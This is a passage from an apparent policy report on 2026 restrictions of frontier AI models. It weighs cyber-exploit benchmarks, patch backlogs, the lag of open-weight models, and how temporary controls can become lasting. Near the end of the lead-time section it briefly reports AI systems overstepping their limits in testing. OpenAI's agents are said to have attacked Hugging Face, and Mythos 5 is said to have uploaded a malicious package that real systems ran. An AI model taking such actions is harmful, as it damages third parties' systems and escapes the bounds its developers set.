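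Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists the three measures Amodei wanted instead: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The tests would spare startups and academics whose models are less capable, but they could amount to a ban on the most capable open models, even though Amodei opposes banning the whole category. A developer can add better filters to a closed model that fails a test and then sell it, but users can remove the filters from an open model, so a regulator might never approve one that fails. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer.

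Amodei disagreed with the signers mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

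The signers' argument is strongest for software, where the same model that finds a flaw can help fix it. But the most capable models are general-purpose, so publishing a model's weights to help people defend their networks would also give everyone whatever ability it has to work with biological viruses.

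## Whether the danger was real and restriction bought time

Amodei and the signers of the open-weight letter disagree about whether wide access to a model helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on how much the restricted models added to what attackers could already do, and on how defenders used the time they got. Mythos Preview is the best case to study, because Anthropic, its partners, its critics and two governments have all published figures on it.

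### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do harm, such as running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. A model can be much better at one of these steps than the other, and much of the argument about Mythos Preview comes from treating the two as a single ability.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for software flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. To narrow the search, Claude first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain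 a flaw, and each copy of the model then concentrated on one file.

This method found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

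In one test of the models' ability to write exploits, the researchers gave each model 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a success rate of 72.4% for Mythos Preview and less than 1% for Opus 4.6, the public model that came before it. Each attempt began with a known crash and targeted only the engine, not the complete browser.

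*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the models on two harder tests that academic researchers built, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the makers of ExploitBench checked the ExploitBench results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested models with a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

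| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Exploit 50 known flaws, five attempts each | 181 of 250 attempts | 2 of 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | Run any code through 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21 flaws | None |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, two hours each, with some defences off | 157 flaws | 15 flaws |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated network in 32 steps | 22 steps on average | 16 steps on average |

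AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

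*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview, whereas Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier version in two weeks. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing's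 credits had also given them more to spend on the search.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned its code with several other AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. There may have been little left to find, since curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, but the result suggests that the older tools had missed very little.

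### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Within days of the announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. In the test, eight models received the piece of code containing Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that can give an attacker complete control of a machine. All eight spotted it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

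But Fort had already done the hardest part of the search. The models received the one function that mattered and an explanation of where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a professional penetration tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt even told the models to consider the arithmetic that causes the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the test did not show the models could find and exploit the flaws unaided.

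Finding a flaw in code known to be flawed is easier than searching a whole program, mainly because a model searching a program can also flag sound code by mistake. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 10% of the sound ones. It will report 9 real flaws and 999 false alarms, so about 99% of the reports a person checks will be false. If the model flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, it would report the same 9 flaws and about 10 false alarms. Both models would get the same score on a test that supplies only flawed code.

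Fort later tested for false alarms. Six models each checked the patched FreeBSD function three times, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Skill at writing exploits helps a model tell real flaws from false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may be largely that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

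Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five public models the whole file instead of just the vulnerable function. According to the tables in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 tests, and didn't fully explain the flaw in any of those 3. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and part of its mechanism every time.

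Semgrep's test is weaker than it looks, though, because each model had only eight attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A model with a 1% chance of spotting a flaw in one attempt has an 8% chance of finding it in eight attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Another company, Vidoc Security, split the code into chunks before showing it to the models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 then found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. A patient attacker with a good system around a public model could probably have found some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

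Public models could also write some exploits. The security blog flyingpenguin, a hostile and second-hand source, reports that Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours on 29 March, after FreeBSD's maintainers published the fix and before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This makes the FreeBSD exploit a poor showcase, though one success on a fairly simple flaw doesn't outweigh the difference between 2 and 181 successes on Firefox.

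The danger was therefore real, but narrower than the announcement suggested. Mythos Preview added serious offensive ability in writing exploits, where it was far ahead of every model the public could use in April, but it probably added much less in finding flaws. Most of the sceptics' tests are about finding flaws, so they don't refute the claim about exploits, and several sceptics have something to sell. (Schneier cites AISLE's results in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and, according to the penetration tester's essay, advises the company.) Nobody has shown that the model could break into a well-defended network.

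### What defenders repaired

By Anthropic's count, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. There is no public total of how many they fixed. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," and its 271 fixes suggest that a well-staffed company could make good use of early access.

Outsiders can count the repairs in open-source software, where Anthropic searches for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard figures on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the later ones come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

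| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between those dates, while Anthropic reported about 150 a week. The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog. That estimate is probably too high, since Anthropic's count misses some patches and maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing.

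The delays begin before maintainers hear of a flaw. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94% of those to be real. Maintainers tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both had assessed, and found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Only part of the backlog is therefore dangerous, but that part is still large.

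By 22 May, more than six of the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 had passed, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Under the head-start calculation, defenders this slow gain little from a few extra weeks. Fable 5's filters were meant to protect the software that was still unpatched. Also on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, but it released one 18 days later. Its engineers may have finished the new filters in that time, but the release date evidently depended on their progress rather than the maintainers'.

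Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers.

Some of the repair work didn't need a restricted model. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the open-source rate. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. This supports the view that staff are scarcer than good models.

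A patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. By October an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A patch was therefore worth more if users installed it before attackers had such models. This is one of the better arguments for restricting a model early, and for shipping fixes faster.

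### How long the lead lasted

A lead over criminals ends, at the latest, when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate this lead by measuring how long ago the best closed models first matched the current best open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated this gap at 6 to 7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months since January.

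Measuring open models' lag in months can be misleading when progress speeds up. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An eight-month gap at the older pace is a factor of 2 in ability, and a gap of five and a half months at the newer pace is a factor of about 2.25, so open models had got closer in time but not in ability. Defenders care mostly about the time, because it is how long they have to patch.

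In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on general tests. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it well behind them at hacking. On ExploitBench it produced no exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models produced them for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It still finished the attack once in ten attempts, so anyone with enough computing power could now run a model capable of taking over a small, badly defended network.

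There are several reasons for this difference. A general index averages over many subjects, so a model can score well despite being poor at one. An exploit also requires a long chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result, whereas an exam gives credit for each correct answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. This would make sense because American developers block many requests for exploits, so their models' answers contain little hacking for a Chinese lab to copy.

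Developers can also close the gap deliberately. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. In August it announced a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, and it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on the same test, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports. These scores are weak evidence that the lead lasted four months, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Epoch's broader index puts GLM-5.3 where closed models stood six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

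On that estimate, no open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, six months after its announcement. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of its level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which still looks about right. AISI warned that its own estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat a jump this large.

These comparisons probably overstate what criminals could do with the closed models. The British and American testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but a criminal would have to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the testers from using it to write exploits. A criminal who can't get past a stronger model's safeguards may find a weaker model without effective safeguards more useful.

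A lead over outsiders also does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows that limiting which customers can use a model does not remove the risk from its developer's own use. Anthropic had smaller accidents. During a test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, treating it as part of a simulation, and 15 real systems ran the package before it was removed about an hour later, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

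### What the delay achieved

Restriction bought time, but how much depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. It bought nine weeks compared with selling a filtered model in April. Mozilla and probably other large partners used those weeks well, while open-source maintainers could fix only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found. Compared with publishing the weights, restriction bought at least six months, but most of that longer lead came from keeping the weights private, which Anthropic would have done even if it had sold the model to everyone on the first day.

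Nobody can observe what would have happened with open release. The absence of a disaster in 2026 doesn't show who is right, because supporters of restriction can say that it worked and critics can say that there was never much to prevent. Critics also point out that OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so its release provides little evidence about how dangerous a model of Mythos Preview's ability would be without filters.

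GLM-5.3 may provide a partial test, since its weights are public and it can turn fresh patches into exploits. Researchers could compare how quickly attackers exploited newly patched flaws, and how quickly users installed the patches, before and after its release. Other models improved over the same months, so the comparison would be rough. The case for delaying the next such model would be stronger if attacks on newly patched software rose sharply and defenders didn't speed up, and weaker if defenders used the open model to keep pace.

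## How temporary restrictions can become lasting control

Most of the restrictions of 2026 were presented as temporary. Anthropic intended to release models like Mythos Preview once it had good enough safeguards, and OpenAI called its restricted programme temporary. Such measures could still last even if the companies are sincere, because a restriction can create new reasons for keeping it, and these may have little to do with the original danger.

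### Path dependence and the ratchet

Path dependence means that early choices become harder to reverse later. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied it in technologies that compete for users, and he and colleagues modelled it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first draw moves one colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. Technologies can behave like this because each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. Its makers have already paid the setup costs and get better at making it with practice, and users want what other people have.

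The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that early choices are even harder to reverse in politics than in markets. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a bad law usually has no competitor, and the people it puts in charge can use their position to protect it. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a rule hard to repeal. This isn't always bad, since it protects good rules too.

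In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of American government. The government takes new powers in a war or a depression. It gives up many of them afterwards, but not all, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs focused more on authority than on spending, because a power can survive for years without anyone using it. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict wartime commerce, and President Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country.

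Higgs also thought that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes, because the public sees the cost of a command less clearly. Restrictions on a model are a good example, since the people who can't use it bear the losses, which never appear in a budget.

Ordinary growth is easy to mistake for a ratchet, though. American government was growing for other reasons too, so it would probably have been larger after each crisis anyway. Similarly, if AI models become more dangerous every few months, restrictions on them might grow just because the danger does.

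### Reasons to keep a restriction

The June directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, but it set a precedent. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published that same day by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that the supposedly voluntary executive order had really set up involuntary licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the same charge about the framework officials finished in August. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior official who described the June controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". That may be true, but officials who have seen such controls work within hours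 may use them sooner next time.

Short restrictions also tend to end before a court rules on them. According to the legal website Just Security, courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But the June directive relied on existing export law, and nobody tested it in court before the government lifted it. Judges can suspend a measure within weeks, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but her final ruling took until late August. The government can therefore impose a restriction for a few weeks, lift it before a judge decides whether it was lawful, and remain able to use the same power again.

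A voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice without any order. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June that voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become standards of care, meaning the conduct expected of a reasonably careful company. A developer that skipped the government's review might have to explain that decision after an accident. The firm also warned that companies that stay out could face informal pressure.

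A fixed threshold can widen a restriction without anyone deciding to widen it. If the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models stays the same while models improve, a developer's best model will cross it one year and its cheapest model the next. The GPT-5.6 preview already included Luna, a cheap model. The NSA can avoid this by raising the threshold regularly, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

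Offices created for an emergency also need work after it ends. The arrangements in the June order all need staff, and Anthropic promised matching teams, including one to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. The people in these jobs will keep finding risks, partly because real risks exist. But there is little sign so far of an entrenched bureaucracy. The Atlantic Council describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main model tester, as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

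Secrecy makes temporary restrictions harder to challenge. The White House had still not published its framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covered among the things the public did not know. There are good reasons to hide some details, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test. But if the threshold is secret, companies can't argue that their models fall below it, and voters can't object that it is out of date.

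Some companies gain from the exclusion of others. RUSI suggests that early-access status can give a company a "moat" against competitors and an advantage in winning government contracts. The few companies that benefit know what they have, so they will find it easier to organise than the many excluded companies, which may not know what they are missing. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders did organise in June, writing an open letter against the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the government had just taken the models away from everyone, including those with privileged access.

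Approved customers can also become dependent. A bank that has rebuilt its security work around Mythos 5 would probably accept new conditions rather than lose access. Developers are in a similar position with the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a government that can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, and warns that China's registration process for AI turned into licensing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded several promises by Anthropic, including one to coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic might have made most of them anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the Atlantic Council objects that the two sides agreed on the terms in private, which leaves the next company with no clear guidance.

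### When access speeds up research

Restricted access could also last because the strongest models help those who have them build even stronger ones. Whether this widens their lead depends on how access affects development, as a simple calculation with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a single number measures a model's capability, insiders' models improve by 10% a month, and outsiders get every model three months late. Insiders are then 1.1³, or about 1.33, times ahead. Their lead is the same after ten years, because outsiders' models improve just as fast. A six-month delay would put insiders about 1.77 times ahead, but that lead wouldn't grow either.

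Now suppose instead that both groups start at the same level, but access to the strongest model speeds up the insiders' research, so they improve by 10% a month and outsiders by 7%. After t months, the insiders' level is (1.10/1.07)^t times the outsiders'. That ratio is about 1.94 after 24 months and still growing. At 7% a month, the outsiders would then need almost ten months to reach the insiders' current level, and this lag would grow by about 12 days with each further month.

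| Outsiders' monthly progress | Insiders' lead after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9% | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 7% | 1.39 | 1.94 | 3.77 |

The argument assumes that access itself makes insiders progress faster than outsiders. Even an advantage of one percentage point a month would then widen their lead over time, whereas a restriction of any fixed length would otherwise produce a constant lead.

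The calculation also assumes that outsiders learn nothing from insiders. In practice, outsiders read papers, hire away staff and train on the outputs of public models. If this closes a tenth of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) each month, the lead levels off at about 1.32, nearly the same as with the three-month delay. If it closes only a twentieth, the lead levels off at 1.74. A self-reinforcing lead therefore lasts only if its holders also keep their methods fairly secret.

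There is now some evidence on the speed of insiders' research. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October and found that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models.

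Anthropic roughly defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress has doubled and AI doing the research is a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed its early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the investigation, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

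This is good evidence that AI speeds up its makers' research, but much weaker evidence that exclusive access does. OpenAI and Google have strong internal models, so exclusive access may not widen Anthropic's lead over them at all. Startups and universities have to use what they can buy. If they can buy nearly the same model, their research speeds up too, and Anthropic's lead over them stays roughly constant. Anthropic sells everyone Fable, which is Mythos with more filters. But Fable 5 filters requests about developing frontier models, which makes it worse at the kind of work that matters most in the calculation.

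Outsiders will struggle to learn which assumption is closer to the truth. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. The redactions are probably sensible if the worry is reckless competitors, but they also protect Anthropic's lead.

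In November Amodei proposed that legislation on frontier AI include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. His aim is safety, but limiting how much a developer's AI can contribute to the developer's research would also slow the growth of the developer's lead.

### Atomic secrets, encryption and surveillance

The US government has restricted dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

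Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The act made the government the only legal owner of the material for atomic bombs and created a category of information called "restricted data". An idea about how to build a bomb was secret from the moment somebody had it, even somebody who had never worked for the government. It stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

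The monopoly this protected ended by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The United States then loosened some of the controls. A 1954 law let private companies run licensed reactors, and in 1958 the government resumed sharing weapons information with Britain. But restricted data is still a legal category 80 years after it was created. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had no access to classified papers. The government dropped the case only after others published similar information.

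Atomic secrecy had no expiry date, a permanent agency administered it, and few companies stood to make money from ending it. The danger was also real and remains so. The spread of the technology ended the American monopoly but not the secrecy, because there were always other countries without the bomb.

US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could easily export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. Officials kept this limit while computers got faster, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days with borrowed computing time. By then anyone could download strong encryption from the internet, and foreign companies were selling it.

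American software companies lobbied hard for permission to sell strong encryption abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, or a ban on speech before it occurs, but later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, though some controls remain today. The weak export version of encryption also survived in software that nobody had cleaned up, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on it.

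Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Neither of the other regimes had this safeguard, but it did not work very well. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two, section 215, became the basis for a secret programme that collected the phone records of most Americans. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013 by leaking classified documents. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Section 215 was about to expire again, so Congress had to act, and in June it ended the bulk collection. The expanded power itself lapsed in 2020. In 2008 Congress also let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and it renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

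So a sunset clause alone isn't enough to end a temporary power. It forces a vote, but lawmakers will usually renew the power if they know little about how officials use it and fear blame for the next attack. The phone programme ended because the expiry date came after a leak and a court ruling. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders against AI models expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The evidence requirement seems at least as important as the date.

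Open-weight models have a lot in common with encryption. They are software, foreign companies make good ones, and many American businesses want to use them. The courts may also limit restrictions on them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, although it says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and not its weights. Training frontier models looks more like atomic energy, because it needs scarce equipment that governments can track and only a few organisations can do it.

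The biggest difference from the 1990s may be the industry's position. Almost every American software company lost sales because of the encryption rules, and none had a special exemption worth protecting. In AI, the most influential companies also have privileged access. They may oppose a restriction that shuts down their own products, as Anthropic did in June, without opposing one that mainly keeps others out.

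### Which restrictions of 2026 lasted

The events of 2026 partly fit the ratchet. The strictest measure, the June shutdown, was lifted within three weeks. But at the end of the summer the government had more say over access than it had in the spring, when it had no known role in approving an AI company's customers.

| Outcome | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted after 18 days |
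| Lapsed | Limit on GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | General release after 13 days |
| Persisted | Approval for less filtered Mythos models | Still required for Mythos 5.2 in November |
| Persisted | Secrecy of the framework | Still unpublished in mid-October |
| Grew | Government access to models before release | Voluntary in June's order, then part of Anthropic's promises after the shutdown |
| Grew | Government approval of partners | A one-off in June, then reportedly a standing programme in July |
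| Grew | Fable 5's cybersecurity filters | Already the strictest Anthropic had used, and stricter after the shutdown |

The measures that lapsed were conspicuous and annoyed many customers. The ones that persisted or grew mostly involve arrangements between companies and officials that the public can't see. The mechanisms above would predict this, though two lapsed measures are a small sample.

Mythos is harder to classify, because the restriction persisted while access widened. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic expected to open a broader trusted access programme "soon", and it did so in the autumn. When it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the new Mythos, and the price per token had fallen by 68% since April. But separate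 Fable and Mythos tiers are now a regular feature of each release, which they were not a year earlier.

Some proposals would extend the controls. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the mandatory tests Amodei called for in June would cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research as well as hacking. A law requiring these tests would increase the government's power, but courts and voters could see the increase, unlike the quiet growth that worries Higgs's readers.

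Other developments point the other way. The September accord between President Trump and six AI companies relied on the companies to police themselves. The government's plan for vetting models was also narrower than it might have been. In August, less than two weeks after Nvidia and others published their letter defending open models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models.

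Eight months is too short to show that controls tighten without later loosening. Models also became much more capable between April and November, so a government that was only matching its controls to the danger would have done some of the same things. A better test would be whether the government lifts restrictions on a model after the reason for them has gone.

### How rivals and open models erode control

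The main argument against this is that nobody can hold a lead in AI for long enough to entrench it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and within months other organisations had larger models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage Amodei wrote in November, which says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that keeps a model from its customers for a year will probably lose them to a competitor.

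Restrictions can also encourage substitutes. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models and that Latin American countries have developed their own model, Latam-GPT. Foreign substitutes also helped defeat the encryption controls.

These are strong arguments against anyone keeping a particular ability exclusive, but they are weaker against the claim that somebody will always have exclusive use of the newest one. If open models stay six or seven months behind, every ability reaches the public within about that time, but the leading labs always remain that far ahead. Whether that lead matters depends on the calculation above. A constant half-year lead is useful to a spy agency or a hedge fund but isn't permanent control, though a growing lead could be.

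Competition between leading labs does not guarantee public access either. If three companies each reserve an equally strong model for approved users, none of them has a monopoly, but the public cannot use any of the three models. Competition gives the public access only if one company decides to sell what the others withhold. Companies have often done so in the past, but a government that approves every company's partner list could stop them.

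Strong open models may not remain available either. Their developers publish weights because it suits them, and a company that caught up with the frontier might prefer to sell access. The November rule on renting chips could slow the Chinese labs that make most of the strongest open models. Distillation gets harder as American developers protect their models' reasoning. Each of these measures has a respectable justification, but together they reduce the leakage of capabilities that keeps the insiders' lead from growing.

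### What to watch

Several observations over the next year or two would help to tell lasting control from a passing phase.

| Observation | If control is passing | If control is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on abilities that open models already have | Developers and officials drop them | They stay in place |
| Threshold for covered frontier models | Rises as public models improve | Stays put and catches cheaper models |
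| Emergency orders | Each one needs new evidence | Officials repeat them on the same grounds |
| Time between internal use and public release | Stays short or shrinks | Grows with each generation |
| Progress of labs compared with outside developers | Similar rates | Labs pull further ahead |

Whether companies lift restrictions on abilities that open models already have is probably the most informative test, because it distinguishes restrictions that only tighten from those that respond to growing danger. Once anyone can download a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview did, requiring approval to use a closed model with the same ability protects almost nobody. Anthropic's own researchers expected such models to be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027. If a security worker still needs approval to get that much help from a closed model in late 2027, the original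 reason can't explain the restriction. The company might have an innocent reason for keeping it, such as fear of lawsuits or the cost of rewriting its filters, but reasons like these also make temporary restrictions last.

Outsiders can make that comparison themselves with public models. The gap between internal and public models matters more in the long run and is much harder to observe. METR's investigation shows that a company can let outsiders measure this gap, but Anthropic chose to allow the investigation and decided which evidence to publish.

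## Whether the public, AI workers and allied governments accept the justifications

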